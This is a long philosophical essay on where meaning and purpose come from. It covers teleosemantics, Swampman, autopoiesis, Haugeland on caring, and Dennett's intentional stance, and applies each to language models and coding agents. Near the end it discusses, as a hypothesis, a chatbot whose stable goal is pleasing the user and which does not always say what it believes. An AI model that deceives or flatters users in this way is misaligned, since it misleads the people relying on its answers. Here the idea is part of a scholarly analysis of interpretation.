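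Some philosophers accept that the frog's signal has no definite content. Dennett sees no problem in this, and Karl Bergman compares it to ordinary vagueness, which he thinks needn't extend to human beliefs. This is reasonable for frogs, but the theory introduced functions to provide a definite standard of error. If nothing settles whether the frog is wrong about the pellet, functions haven't provided that standard for its signal.

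### A man without a history

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident in a swamp and forming an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. But evolution didn't select any of Swampman's parts, and he has learned nothing, so on standard versions of teleosemantics his heart has no function and his thoughts are not about anything.

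Many people find this impossible to believe, but Neander and Millikan think they are mistaken. In the real world, anything as intricate as an eye comes from selection or design, so we assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing. We can be wrong about this, just as people in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, although there could be no such thing. Papineau makes the weaker claim that teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter if they could be something else in a world that contains Swampman.

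Consciousness makes the case harder. If conscious experience depends only on what happens inside the body, then Swampman has experiences as soon as he exists. When he looks at a tomato, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that state already has content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on what is inside the body. Neander and Papineau deny that a conscious being must have states that are about anything, but Searle could not accept either answer.

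Other theorists change the account of functions. Bence Nanay explains a part's function by what it would contribute to the organism's survival and reproduction, whatever its past. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, also allows functions to come from a shorter history, in which a process has helped keep the organism itself alive. On Shea's account, Swampman could begin to acquire functions soon after he leaves the swamp.

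The Swampman example counts against explaining content by a long history, and it supports Sloman's claim that a random event could produce a working mind. But it doesn't show that content can exist without purposes, because anyone who thinks Swampman has beliefs about Davidson's friends will also think he wants to talk to them.

### What training selects for

A language model has a history because developers adjusted it repeatedly during training. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argued that this process could give it functions that concern the world. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains their argument and objects to part of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a model's lack of direct contact with the world is decisive. People today can think about Aristotle even though only texts and testimony connect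 them with him. But a model that has learned only to predict words seems to have a function that concerns words.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary case. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anybody hears about it and most people still write "Warsaw". A model that also writes "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. To find out which task the model has, Williams looks at what training reinforced, much as a biologist might ask what frogs gained from snapping at specks.

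In the first stage of training, the model learns only to predict text, so predicting a falsehood counts as success if the text contains it. True sentences are often likely, but only likelihood affects how training changes the model. Williams concludes that this stage selects for probable text.

Many developers then train the model on human ratings. People choose the better of two answers, and a second network, called a *reward model*, learns from their choices to score answers as they would. If raters reject an answer because it is false, its falsity is part of why the model becomes less likely to write similar answers. Williams therefore thinks this training can give a model the task of producing answers that are appropriate because of what they mean, including true ones.

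The model raises the same problem as the frog. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and those who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw". The model's function could be to name the capital, in which case the raters made a mistake, or to write what raters approve of, in which case "Warsaw" is a success. Neander's approach would favour approval, since that is what the training process can detect. On Millikan's approach, the function would depend on what the people who use the answers need, and a traveller needs the truth.

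Grindrod doubts that ratings can make so much difference. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, already wrote impressive text before any such training, and it would be odd if a relatively small addition gave content to states that had none. The argument isn't convincing as it stands, because a function depends on what a process selects for, not on how much it improves performance. A short period of learning can give a brain state a new function. Grindrod's argument about the first stage is better. A model could presumably learn to predict text well in an invented language whose words referred to nothing, so success at prediction doesn't depend on words being about the world.

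Even a model whose only task is to predict words might represent the world in order to predict them. For example, to predict what someone who knows little geography would write, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Williams therefore also asks what particular states inside a model are for, and discusses two experiments that bear on this.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) showed models the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. They found that certain layers add a vector that changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", the answer tended to become "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but it worked often enough to suggest that the model uses a relation between countries and capitals, though this could still be a relation between the words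 for them.

Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the activity in language models that seemed to encode a city's latitude and longitude. When they shifted the encoded position away from the real one, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that these models had only learned to predict text, so the researchers should have tested whether the change made the models worse at predicting likely words. They also didn't compare the apparent map with patterns in the text. Writers probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. A researcher could adjust a model's states to fit either the real capitals or the common word pairs, and see which change improves its performance more. Until someone does this, the experiments give more support to the claim that models use these internal structures than to the claim that the structures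 are about places.

Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to the words a model writes instead of to the states inside it. Words have functions because of what speakers and hearers have done with them. The example in Bar-On's notes is "help", which people go on shouting because others come to help often enough. If nobody ever came, the custom would die out. A model takes its words from a language that already works in this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises Grindrod as concluding that a model's outputs have linguistic content because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. This doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

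The conclusion, like Stone and Stojnić's, is that a model's words have meanings that come from earlier speakers. But if the model must use a mapping onto the world, what happens inside it matters after all. The experiments on capitals and coordinates haven't settled whether it uses such a mapping or only a mapping onto other words.

### Functions that come from users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a model's training is the wrong place to look for its functions. Frogs evolved, but people make AI systems and use them for their own purposes. The paper proposes that a system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it has only learned to predict text.

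Engineers don't choose the parts of a neural network one by one and often don't know what they do. The paper argues that these parts can still have functions, using the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The minerals have the function of forming these plates because the Romans wanted concrete that would last in the sea, even though they knew nothing about the plates. Likewise, a state inside a chatbot can have the function of carrying information about capitals if this is how it helps the chatbot answer questions, and it misrepresents when it carries the wrong information.

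Deployment functions are meant to suit researchers who study the insides of models. These researchers usually want to know why a system fails at the job people now give it, and a fact about its training may not explain the failure. In the story about Poland, if a travel company's chatbot writes "Warsaw", the chatbot is wrong, whatever its training rewarded.

But this makes content depend on what people want from the system. If a novelist uses the same model to imagine a Poland whose capital never moved, "Kraków" is no longer an error, although nothing inside the model has changed. The model's states would then have derived intentionality, as Searle says all of a computer's symbols do. That may be all an engineer needs to repair a chatbot, but the purposes still belong to the people who use it.

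## The view that understanding needs something at stake

If a travel company's chatbot names the wrong capital, the company may lose a customer, but nothing happens to the chatbot. Some philosophers think this is why the chatbot understands nothing, because a system can understand only if things can go well or badly for the system itself. Hans Jonas reached this view by asking what an organism has to do to stay alive, and John Haugeland by asking what people care about when they read a story or test a theory.

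### From metabolism to meaning

An organism has to keep replacing its material to go on existing, whereas a stone can persist by keeping the same material. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas argued that this gives even the simplest organism a kind of freedom, because it doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but also a need, because it must always get more material. Its surroundings therefore matter to it in a way that nothing matters to a stone.

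The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela came to a similar view from the study of cells. In the early 1970s, he and Humberto Maturana described a living cell as *autopoietic*, or self-producing. The cell's chemical reactions make its membrane, and the membrane keeps together the chemicals that react. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, combined this idea with Jonas's. Their argument has roughly four steps:

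1. A cell exists only as long as it keeps producing its own parts.
2. Its activity is therefore directed at keeping itself going, and this is its basic purpose.
3. This purpose sets a standard, or *norm*: what helps the cell to continue is good for it, and what threatens it is bad.
4. The cell's surroundings therefore have significance for it, as things to approach or avoid.

Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo call this activity of giving significance to things *sense-making*. Varela's example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Many bacteria swim straight for a moment, tumble, and set off in a new direction. They tumble less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so they gradually move to where there is more of it. Sugar can dissolve, spread out and cross a membrane whether or not anything eats it. But Weber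 and Varela quote an earlier paper in which Varela says that sucrose has no "food significance" until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep going.

This view reverses Sloman's contrast between the plant and the computer. A leaf's cells use oxygen to release energy for rebuilding themselves, so on this view they use it for a purpose of their own. The small machine with numbered cells uses "7" to select a cell, but it doesn't need to select anything to exist. The reversal concerns only purposes, because oxygen is significant for the plant on this view but still isn't a symbol of anything.

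The claim is also easier to defend for the leaf's cells than for the whole plant. Weber and Varela say that a many-celled organism doesn't produce itself the way a cell does, and that it gets its autonomy and sense-making through its nervous system. A plant has no nervous system. Many organisms also depend on others to stay alive. A cow can't digest grass without the microbes in its gut, so it isn't obvious whether the "self" it maintains includes them. Reynolds and Baedke (2025), in *From autopoiesis to symbiotic entanglement*, argue that research on metabolism and microbes challenges the ideas of self-production and autonomy for similar reasons.

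Millikan explains a frog's functions by what happened to its ancestors, whereas Jonas and Varela appeal to what an organism needs now. Their view therefore applies even to Swampman, who has no history. He would suffocate within minutes if he stopped breathing, so he has something at stake as soon as he exists.

### Whether a need is a purpose

Jonas also criticised engineers and scientists who explained purpose as control by feedback. A homing torpedo corrects its course by following the sound of a ship, but Jonas replied that it has no purpose of its own and only carries out that of the sailors who fire it, who want to sink the ship. An animal chases its prey because it is hungry, and nothing in the torpedo corresponds to hunger. The torpedo can also sit in storage switched off, whereas an organism ceases to exist if its activity stops.

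This last contrast isn't quite right, because freeze-dried bacteria show almost no activity and can revive years later. Jonas could say that they are alive only in the sense that they can become active again. The more serious problem is the argument's second step, from the fact that a cell's activity keeps it going to the claim that keeping going is its purpose. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat turns wax into vapour and the burning vapour produces more heat. It constantly replaces its matter and goes out without oxygen, but hardly anyone would say that it aims to stay alight.

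A flame doesn't build a membrane or the parts that sustain it, so it isn't autopoietic. But this difference between the flame and the cell doesn't explain why the cell should have a purpose. Weber and Varela say that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation", which states the conclusion without arguing for it. Jonas argues that we know from our own lives what striving to stay alive is like, and that we can recognise it in other organisms because we are organisms too. This is good evidence about a dog, which has a brain and behaves much as we do when it is hungry or frightened, but weak evidence about a bacterium, which shares our metabolism but not our brain. The striving we know from our own lives is also conscious, so Searle could say that our purposes come from consciousness rather than metabolism.

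*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) discusses a non-living system that is harder to dismiss than the flame. Researchers put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and apply about 26,000 volts. Within a minute, the beads form a tree-like structure, which repairs itself when damaged. It also moves towards sources of energy, changes shape to get around obstacles, and sweeps back and forth across the oil, collecting electric charge. The researchers suggest that it follows a simple norm, "behave so as to persist".

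The tree's survival may have a simpler explanation. The system disperses energy much faster once the beads form a tree, and some physicists think systems of this kind generally tend towards states that do so. The tree's survival could then be a side effect of this tendency. But a biologist could also describe a bacterium's swimming entirely in terms of chemistry, so a physical explanation doesn't by itself rule out a purpose. Anyone who thinks the bacterium has a purpose and the beads don't has to find some other difference.

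The proposal that a bacterium's needs control its behaviour fits some bacterial movements better than others. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler found that bacteria swim towards some chemicals they can't use as food, and that mutants unable to digest a sugar may still swim towards it. In those cases, the bacteria respond to a chemical that usually accompanies food, and their need for food doesn't guide them at the time. Natural selection explains why the response is useful, but this explanation relies on the evolutionary history that Jonas and Varela wanted to do without. Some other movements do depend on how well the cell's metabolism is working, so the claim that the bacterium's own condition guides it is more convincing there.

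### Better and worse, or only alive and dead

A well-fed cell and one close to starving are both still producing themselves. If the only norm is to keep doing so, both meet it, and nothing is wrong until one of them dies. But for a norm to guide behaviour, an organism must be able to detect that it is doing badly by that norm while there is still time to do something about it.

Di Paolo accepted in 2005 that self-production is not enough. He argued that an organism must also have *adaptivity*, the ability to register whether its condition is getting better or worse and regulate itself accordingly. In 2014, Xavier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert tried to show where these degrees of better and worse come from. *The Challenge of Normativity* describes their computer model of a very simple metabolism, whose state depends on the amounts of food and of the chemicals that keep its reactions going.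 Some combinations of the two allow the metabolism to continue. For any other combination, one can calculate how much extra food the metabolism would need to recover, and the more it needs, the worse its condition.

The model defines "worse" clearly without mentioning what anybody wants. But it measures only how far the system is from safety, so it does little to explain why one safe condition should be better than another. *The Challenge of Normativity* calls such norms conservative because they concern only keeping an existing organism alive. People have many other aims, and a hunger striker will risk death for one of them. Jonas could say that these aims developed out of the concern for survival, but he would then need to explain how a person can come to put them ahead of it.

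Another gap in the model is that its simple organism moves towards food only because Barandiaran and Egbert added this tendency separately. Nothing in the model's metabolism produces it. They say that an organism built like this would follow its norms only "blindly". Similarly, a deadly dose of radiation is as bad for people as starvation, but we can't sense it and so do nothing to avoid it. Something can therefore be at stake for an organism without affecting what it does.

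Even if a bacterium responds to what is good or bad for it, the response may not be *about* anything. *The Challenge of Normativity* distinguishes between telling better from worse and grasping a meaning. A person can feel vaguely uncomfortable, and want to do something about it, without knowing that the room is stuffy or that her shoes are too tight. Sense-making may begin with signals of this kind, but a thought that could be true or false requires something more. Having something at stake could be necessary for such a thought, but it isn't enough, since the man in the Chinese Room has a great deal at stake and still can't read the symbols.

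### Why computers "don't give a damn"

Haugeland began by observing that when people read a sentence, they constantly use knowledge it doesn't mention. He took one example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who in 1960 asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen." A human translator knows that boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens, so the pen must be a playpen. But if the previous sentence is "They never found the microfilm", the box may be very small and the pen a fountain pen. A program could store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it would also have to work out that size matters here.

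This example is about relevance, and a reader can solve the problem without caring what happens to the box. Haugeland thought that understanding other texts takes more than this. His essay *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) includes a comic tale about a man called Khoja, who looks into a well one evening, sees the moon and decides to rescue it. He lowers a hook, which catches on a rock, and pulls until the hook comes free and he falls backwards. Lying there, he sees the moon in the sky and is very pleased with himself.

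Anyone who knows about reflections can work out Khoja's mistake, but the joke is about his pride. Readers laugh because they know what it is like to take credit for something they didn't do, and they may wince because they have seen friends do it. Someone who had never cared how she appeared to herself or to others could learn that people laugh at this point, but she might not see why it was funny. Haugeland concluded that only a being that cares about who it is can really read. He wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Lemelin, 2025, *Haugeland's understanding*).

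Haugeland predicted in 1985 that a system could not understand talk about people unless it shared some of their characteristics, including what he called "ego involvement". *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* replies that one might understand ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it, and that a system could simulate it without having it. A doctor can understand a patient's terror of spiders without being afraid of them. This is a fair objection to the claim that a reader must share each feeling in a story, but it doesn't show that a reader with no feelings could understand the story, because the doctor has been afraid of other things.

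Language models now resolve sentences like Bar-Hillel's, and they can explain what is funny about Khoja. If Haugeland claimed that a machine that cares about nothing could not do this, then either he was wrong or these models care about something. Lemelin accepts that current models pass the tests that the programs of the 1970s failed, but still denies that they understand. On Lemelin's reading, caring changes what all the other abilities are, so that a being that cares uses its common sense and its grasp of a situation differently, and engineers could not just add caring to a list of abilities like Sloman's.

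This means the models' success doesn't count against the view, but it also makes the view harder to test. If a machine without cares could write everything that a caring reader would write, then we can't tell from its writing whether it understands. Lemelin would have to point to something else that caring does. Haugeland's later work suggests that caring makes it possible to be right or wrong.

### Getting things right

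Haugeland introduced the distinction between original and derived intentionality so that philosophers could ask where aboutness comes from. In his interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he says this amounts to asking how anything can be right or wrong about a thing, depending on the thing itself. His main example is science. A theory allows some experimental results and rules out others, so an experiment may conflict with it. He says that someone who didn't care about such conflicts could not be a scientist.

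Haugeland distinguishes two kinds of responsibility, which the history of astronomy illustrates. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers took responsibility for the mismatch by looking for its cause, and in 1846 they found another planet, Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so they looked for a planet near the sun, but there wasn't one. Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit and replaced Newton's. The deeper kind of responsibility is the willingness to face the possibility of having to give up the whole theory.

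Haugeland is confident that computers can't take responsibility in either sense. A computer can't refuse to run the program with the highest priority, the way a person can refuse to follow a rule she thinks is wrong. He calls the idea that her conscience is only a higher-priority program "absurd, and even vile", but he doesn't refute it. Even if a computer can't refuse to run its program, that program may compare a theory with observations and give the theory up when they conflict. Haugeland would say that the conflict doesn't matter to the machine, but he hasn't shown that it must matter for the theory to be wrong. People who explain error by functions think that it need not.

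Haugeland's demand is also high. Dogs and small children don't test theories, and many adults never question the basic assumptions behind what they believe. Haugeland responds that this responsibility belongs to the kind of original intentionality that only humans have, as far as we know, and that only some people need to show the deeper kind of responsibility. But then his argument applies only to science and other distinctively human thought, and leaves open what simpler understanding requires. He and Jonas agree that computers lack understanding because nothing is at stake for them, but a bacterium meets all of Jonas's requirements for having something at stake without meeting any of Haugeland's.

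### Machines with needs

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that have something at stake. Each robot would have a soft body full of sensors and would have to keep its own condition within the limits it needs to go on working. Engineers usually try to make robots tougher, but Man and Damasio wanted theirs to be vulnerable. They thought that a robot that could be harmed would have a source of motivation and a way to judge its own actions, and that its internal signals might work as feelings do in us.

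Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried a simple version in software in 2022. They trained a neural network to sort pictures of digits or clothes, and arranged for some of the things it recognised to raise or lower the rate at which it could learn. Recognising a picture correctly therefore helped preserve the network's ability to learn. When the researchers kept changing which labels went with which pictures, this network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. So a need can be useful to a machine, but the researchers decided which pictures would help or harm the network, and they could have removed its need by changing the program.

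The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks no algorithm can have goals of its own. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024), he gives three reasons. First, organisms produce themselves and so can set their own goals, whereas people give an algorithm both its goal and the environment it works in. Second, an organism's activity is inseparable from its body, but engineers keep software as independent of hardware as they can. Third, organisms live in a world where most problems are poorly defined, while an algorithm deals only with problems someone has already defined.

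Jaeger's second reason describes a language model well, since its developers can stop it, copy it and run it on another computer. It is a weaker argument against a robot whose body and control system depend on each other. The first reason needs more support, because evolution gave the bacterium its tendencies just as engineers give a robot its own. Unlike the robot, though, the bacterium builds itself. A machine that made and repaired its own parts would remove that difference, and because Jaeger's argument is about algorithms, it doesn't show that such a machine can't be built.

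Di Paolo has suggested that designers could instead build a robot that forms habits which survive only if it keeps practising them, as a path across a field survives only if people keep walking on it. The robot would have a way of behaving to maintain, even if its body needed nothing. Such a robot is easier to build than an artificial cell, but it makes the doubt about needs and purposes more pressing, because it isn't clear why the robot would be worse off when a habit disappears.

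Other philosophers don't think that agency requires self-maintenance. Patrick Butlin argued in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024) that systems trained by reward can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to compare possible actions may even act for reasons. Jonas could accept this argument about pursuing goals and still say that nothing matters to such a system. Sloman thought that information could matter to a machine with the right desires and preferences, so he would ask what else Jonas thought was needed.

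A robot of the kind Man and Damasio describe would have a reason to get some things right. If it ran out of power because its map put the charging point in the wrong room, the mistake would be bad for the robot as well as for its owner. But its needs would give it no such reason to be right about the capital of Poland. People often care about being right even when their survival doesn't depend on it. Haugeland requires a thinker to care in this way, so giving a robot needs would not be enough to meet his requirement.

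## The view that meanings and purposes are ascribed together

Jonas looked for purposes in what an organism needs and Haugeland in what people care about, but Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, started from how people predict one another's behaviour. We expect a thirsty man to go to the tap because we assume he wants water and knows where to find it. Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable in this way.

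### Three ways to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for prediction, which he called *stances*.

- The *physical stance* uses a thing's material and the laws of physics. A cook takes it when she works out what will happen to a pot she has left on the burner.
- The *design stance* assumes that a thing will do what it is designed to do. Anyone can see when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, only the physical stance will help.
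- The *intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good. Someone predicting the next move can ignore the rest by assuming that the player wants to win. This works just as well when the player is a computer whose program the predictor has never seen.

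Whether the intentional stance works doesn't depend on the observer, although observers can choose whether to take it. Without this point, the view would seem to make minds depend on who is looking. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from the movements of particles, and so would never need to mention beliefs. Dennett replied that these Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, they can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone, but they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

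### Why neither comes first

Suppose the traveller turns left at a junction. She may want to reach the station and believe it is on the left, or she may want to avoid it and believe it is on the right. We can infer what she believes from the turn only if we assume something about what she wants, and vice versa.

Dennett's rules for ascribing beliefs and desires require us to ascribe the two together. One rule is to credit a system with all the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. For example, Dennett could easily work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in a room, but he normally has no belief about it because it doesn't interest him. So we need to know a system's desires to list its beliefs. Another rule is to credit the system with wanting whatever it believes is the best means to something else it wants, which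 requires knowing its beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call views of this kind *interpretationism* and say that beliefs and desires come as a "package deal". They quote definitions of both from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A person desires something if she tends to do what would achieve it if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she tends to do what would satisfy her desires if it were true. Each definition relies on the other, but this circularity is harmless if we test beliefs and desires together against what the system does.

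Sloman thought that a program needs a content before it can have the goal of making that content true, and Papineau at first explained beliefs by starting from desires. Interpretationists reject both orders. Dennett applies the point to internal states too, saying that they can be representations only because they help regulate a system whose behaviour we can predict from the intentional stance. He allows even a thermostat a minimal representation of the world, so he might allow one to Sloman's machine with numbered cells. But he would then have to allow the machine a minimal goal as well, whereas Sloman thought that its "7" could refer to a cell even if the machine had no goals.

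### A drinks machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, used a coin-checking device called a "two-bitser" to show how error depends on purpose. The device is part of a drinks machine built in the United States. When someone inserts a quarter, it goes into a state that Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal slugs put it into state Q just as reliably, so we can't tell from physics that accepting a slug is a mistake. It is a mistake only because the people who built the machine and use it want it to detect quarters.

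Someone then moves the machine to Panama. American mints struck the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so a quarter-balboa puts the machine into the same physical state as a US quarter does. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but that state is now the right response to a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter has become a kind of slug.

Dennett says that if the owner of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, it correctly detects the first one it accepts, even if a counter inside still shows the 1,435,792 coins it took in the United States. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first response means nothing, but later ones can count as correct once someone puts it to use.

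Few philosophers object to this account of drinks machines, but Dennett says the same about people. He imagines that someone moves a man called Jones to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species, "schmorses". Jones sees one. Does he believe, falsely, that he sees a horse or, truly, that he sees a schmorse? Dennett thinks there may be no right answer, though many people feel that there must be one even if nobody can find out which it is.

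### Where the robot's purposes come from

Dennett supports this with a story about someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401. She builds a robot to carry her capsule, find energy and keep out of danger. Since she can't give it orders while asleep, it has to form its own plans. It may make alliances with other robots, and one of them might persuade it to stop protecting her.

People who think artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that all the robot's plans get their meaning from the sleeper's purposes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes organisms as "survival machines" that evolution built to preserve their genes. Dennett argues that, if so, our intentionality is derived in the same way as the robot's. In his view, a remembered shopping list has "no more intrinsic intentionality" than a written one. On this account, the derivation ends with natural selection, which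 has no foresight and represents nothing.

This makes our intentionality derived only in the causal sense that Horst distinguished. People write and read a paper list, but natural selection doesn't read anybody's thoughts, so our thoughts could still have original intentionality in the usual sense. Dennett needs a further argument to show that their contents are as indefinite as the drinks machine's.

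Dennett argues that evolution left no record of what it "meant". Many animals have brain circuits that respond strongly to patterns with left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were churches and bridges, almost the only thing with such a pattern was another animal facing the viewer. The circuits might therefore signal "symmetrical pattern" or "someone is looking at you". Dennett thinks that we can support one reading by asking what the circuits are useful for, but that if two readings do equally well, no hidden fact decides between them.

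### Replies from Fodor, Dretske and Searle

When Dennett first used the vending machine as an example, Fodor called it irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Fodor wanted to explain error in human thought without mentioning purposes. If a man mistakes a cow for a horse, the cow makes him think "horse" only because horses already do, whereas horses would make him think it even if cows never did. Fodor concluded that the thought means *horse* and that the man is wrong about the cow. Dennett asked why the thought doesn't mean *horse or something that looks like one*, which would make the man right. He thought Fodor could exclude this reading only by looking inward or by asking what the thought is for.

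Dretske told Dennett that a robot could acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it when it was first built. Dennett answered that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give a state a definite meaning, selection should be able to as well. This is a good objection to treating learning as special, but it doesn't show that meanings are indefinite, because learning and selection might both produce definite ones.

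Searle agrees that behaviour can't settle whether someone wants water or H₂O, and he used the zombie to argue for this. But he is certain from his own conscious thought that there is an answer, so he concludes that something other than behaviour must provide it. Dennett distrusts this certainty. He thinks that people who rely on it have to give up the idea that they are products of natural selection. Searle would reply that evolution produced conscious brains, whose thoughts have definite contents.

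### Mistakes without Mother Nature

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) agreed with much of Dennett's view but not with his use of evolution. He pointed out that people ascribed beliefs to one another long before anybody had heard of natural selection. He also found the drinks machine a poor model. Its owners can change what they want from it, whereas moving an animal doesn't change how its species evolved. The machine also does nothing to get coins, so its goal is hard to identify. And it is so simple that we could say it never makes mistakes without having to say the same of animals.

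Bennett showed how to identify an animal's mistake without knowing its history. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at bits of bark that the wind blows past. It might be trying to catch flies, or anything small and dark. If it also catches flies in other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, this is evidence that it wants flies, and that it probably mistook the windblown bark for a fly. The error depends on a goal, but we can identify the goal from the animal's present behaviour. By this test, even Swampman could make mistakes as soon as he started to act.

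### Thermostats and apple trees

For Dennett, a thing has a mind only if the intentional stance gives us predictive power that we didn't have before. A lectern fails this test. He jokes that the one he is speaking from believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will stay put, but we already knew that lecterns don't move.

Some of his other examples barely meet this requirement. He advises people in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". A gardener with a list of flowering times could choose the same trees without ascribing any conclusions to them.

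Bennett proposed a stricter test, the *unity condition*. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We can predict its movements from the chemical alone, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal finds food by smell or sound, and gets it by running, swimming or climbing. These situations have little in common except that the animal can get food, and its movements have little in common except that they tend to get it. Someone who sees this pattern can predict that the animal will dig if the food is underground, even if nobody has seen it dig. Bennett adds that the pattern must be more than a coincidence. It could hold because evolution kept mechanisms that helped the animal's ancestors get food, or because the animal learns from its successes.

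An ordinary thermostat fails this test because it responds to one thing in one way. Dennett suggests granting it about half a dozen beliefs, but he admits that they are hardly about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank if someone connected it differently. He then imagines improving it with an eye that can recognise people shivering and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It also buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. We can predict that the improved thermostat will get the room warm somehow, and it would be much harder to use it to control a tank.

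Dennett sees no point on the scale from simple to complex systems at which real beliefs begin. Bennett agrees that the difference is one of degree, but thinks the ordinary thermostat is too simple to be on the scale. A tree whose only response to warmth was to flower would fail his test too. There would be a stronger case for ascribing a goal to a plant that met the same need by different means as conditions changed.

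### What a chatbot wants

Sloman thought it risky to take the intentional stance on the basis of behaviour alone, because a machine could have a stored answer to every expected question. He said that the design stance gives a better justification, because we need to know whether the machinery could cope with situations that nobody has anticipated. Dennett can accept this as advice about evidence, since his standard is reliable prediction rather than success in a few tests. He also expects a system that is predictable in many situations to have a complex internal organisation. But Sloman goes further and treats the design as part of what understanding is.

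Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the interpretationist standard. They think models have internal states that represent the world, but point out that a system could have such states and still behave too haphazardly to count as having beliefs and desires. They don't count it against models that most can only write text, since a person who could act only by writing could still want things.

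Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence from games is weak. Mei and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts the offer or leaves both players with nothing. After playing as responder, one version made more generous offers as proposer, while a later version's offers stayed the same. Goldstein and Levinstein take results like these to suggest that models can use game theory. But anything earlier in a conversation can affect what a model writes next, so a change in its offers doesn't show what it wants.

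Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other software, provide better evidence. They divide a task into steps, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. The goal of making the program work connects a wide variety of situations and actions, so these agents come much closer than a thermostat to meeting Bennett's condition. Someone who knows only that the agent's goal is to make the tests pass can predict that it will look for a substitute if a piece of software is missing. This prediction follows less directly from the fact that developers trained the agent to predict text and get good ratings.

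Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The agent's goals come from its user's instructions, it starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and its behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from training and prompts. The source of the goals should not worry an interpretationist much, because an employee can adopt a goal from her manager, and the sleeper's robot gets its main goal from its builder. The lack of memory limits how long an agent can keep a belief, but it doesn't prevent the agent from having one during a session. Some products also now store notes between conversations.

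A more serious problem is that a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to find one set of goals behind everything it writes. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

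The second reply illustrates how meanings and purposes are ascribed together. In the story where Poland's capital moves to Kraków, suppose a chatbot tells a traveller who hasn't heard about the move that the capital is Warsaw. If it wants to inform her, it has a false belief about Poland, but if it wants to please her, it may know about the move and correctly believe that she expects to hear "Warsaw". One could test these interpretations by giving it a task that depends on the capital's real location, such as sending a parcel to the Polish government. If it sends the parcel to Kraków, the second interpretation predicts its behaviour better. If no combination of beliefs and desires predicts what it does across many such cases, interpretationists have no reason to say that it believes or wants anything.

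## Whether a plant has purposes or uses signs

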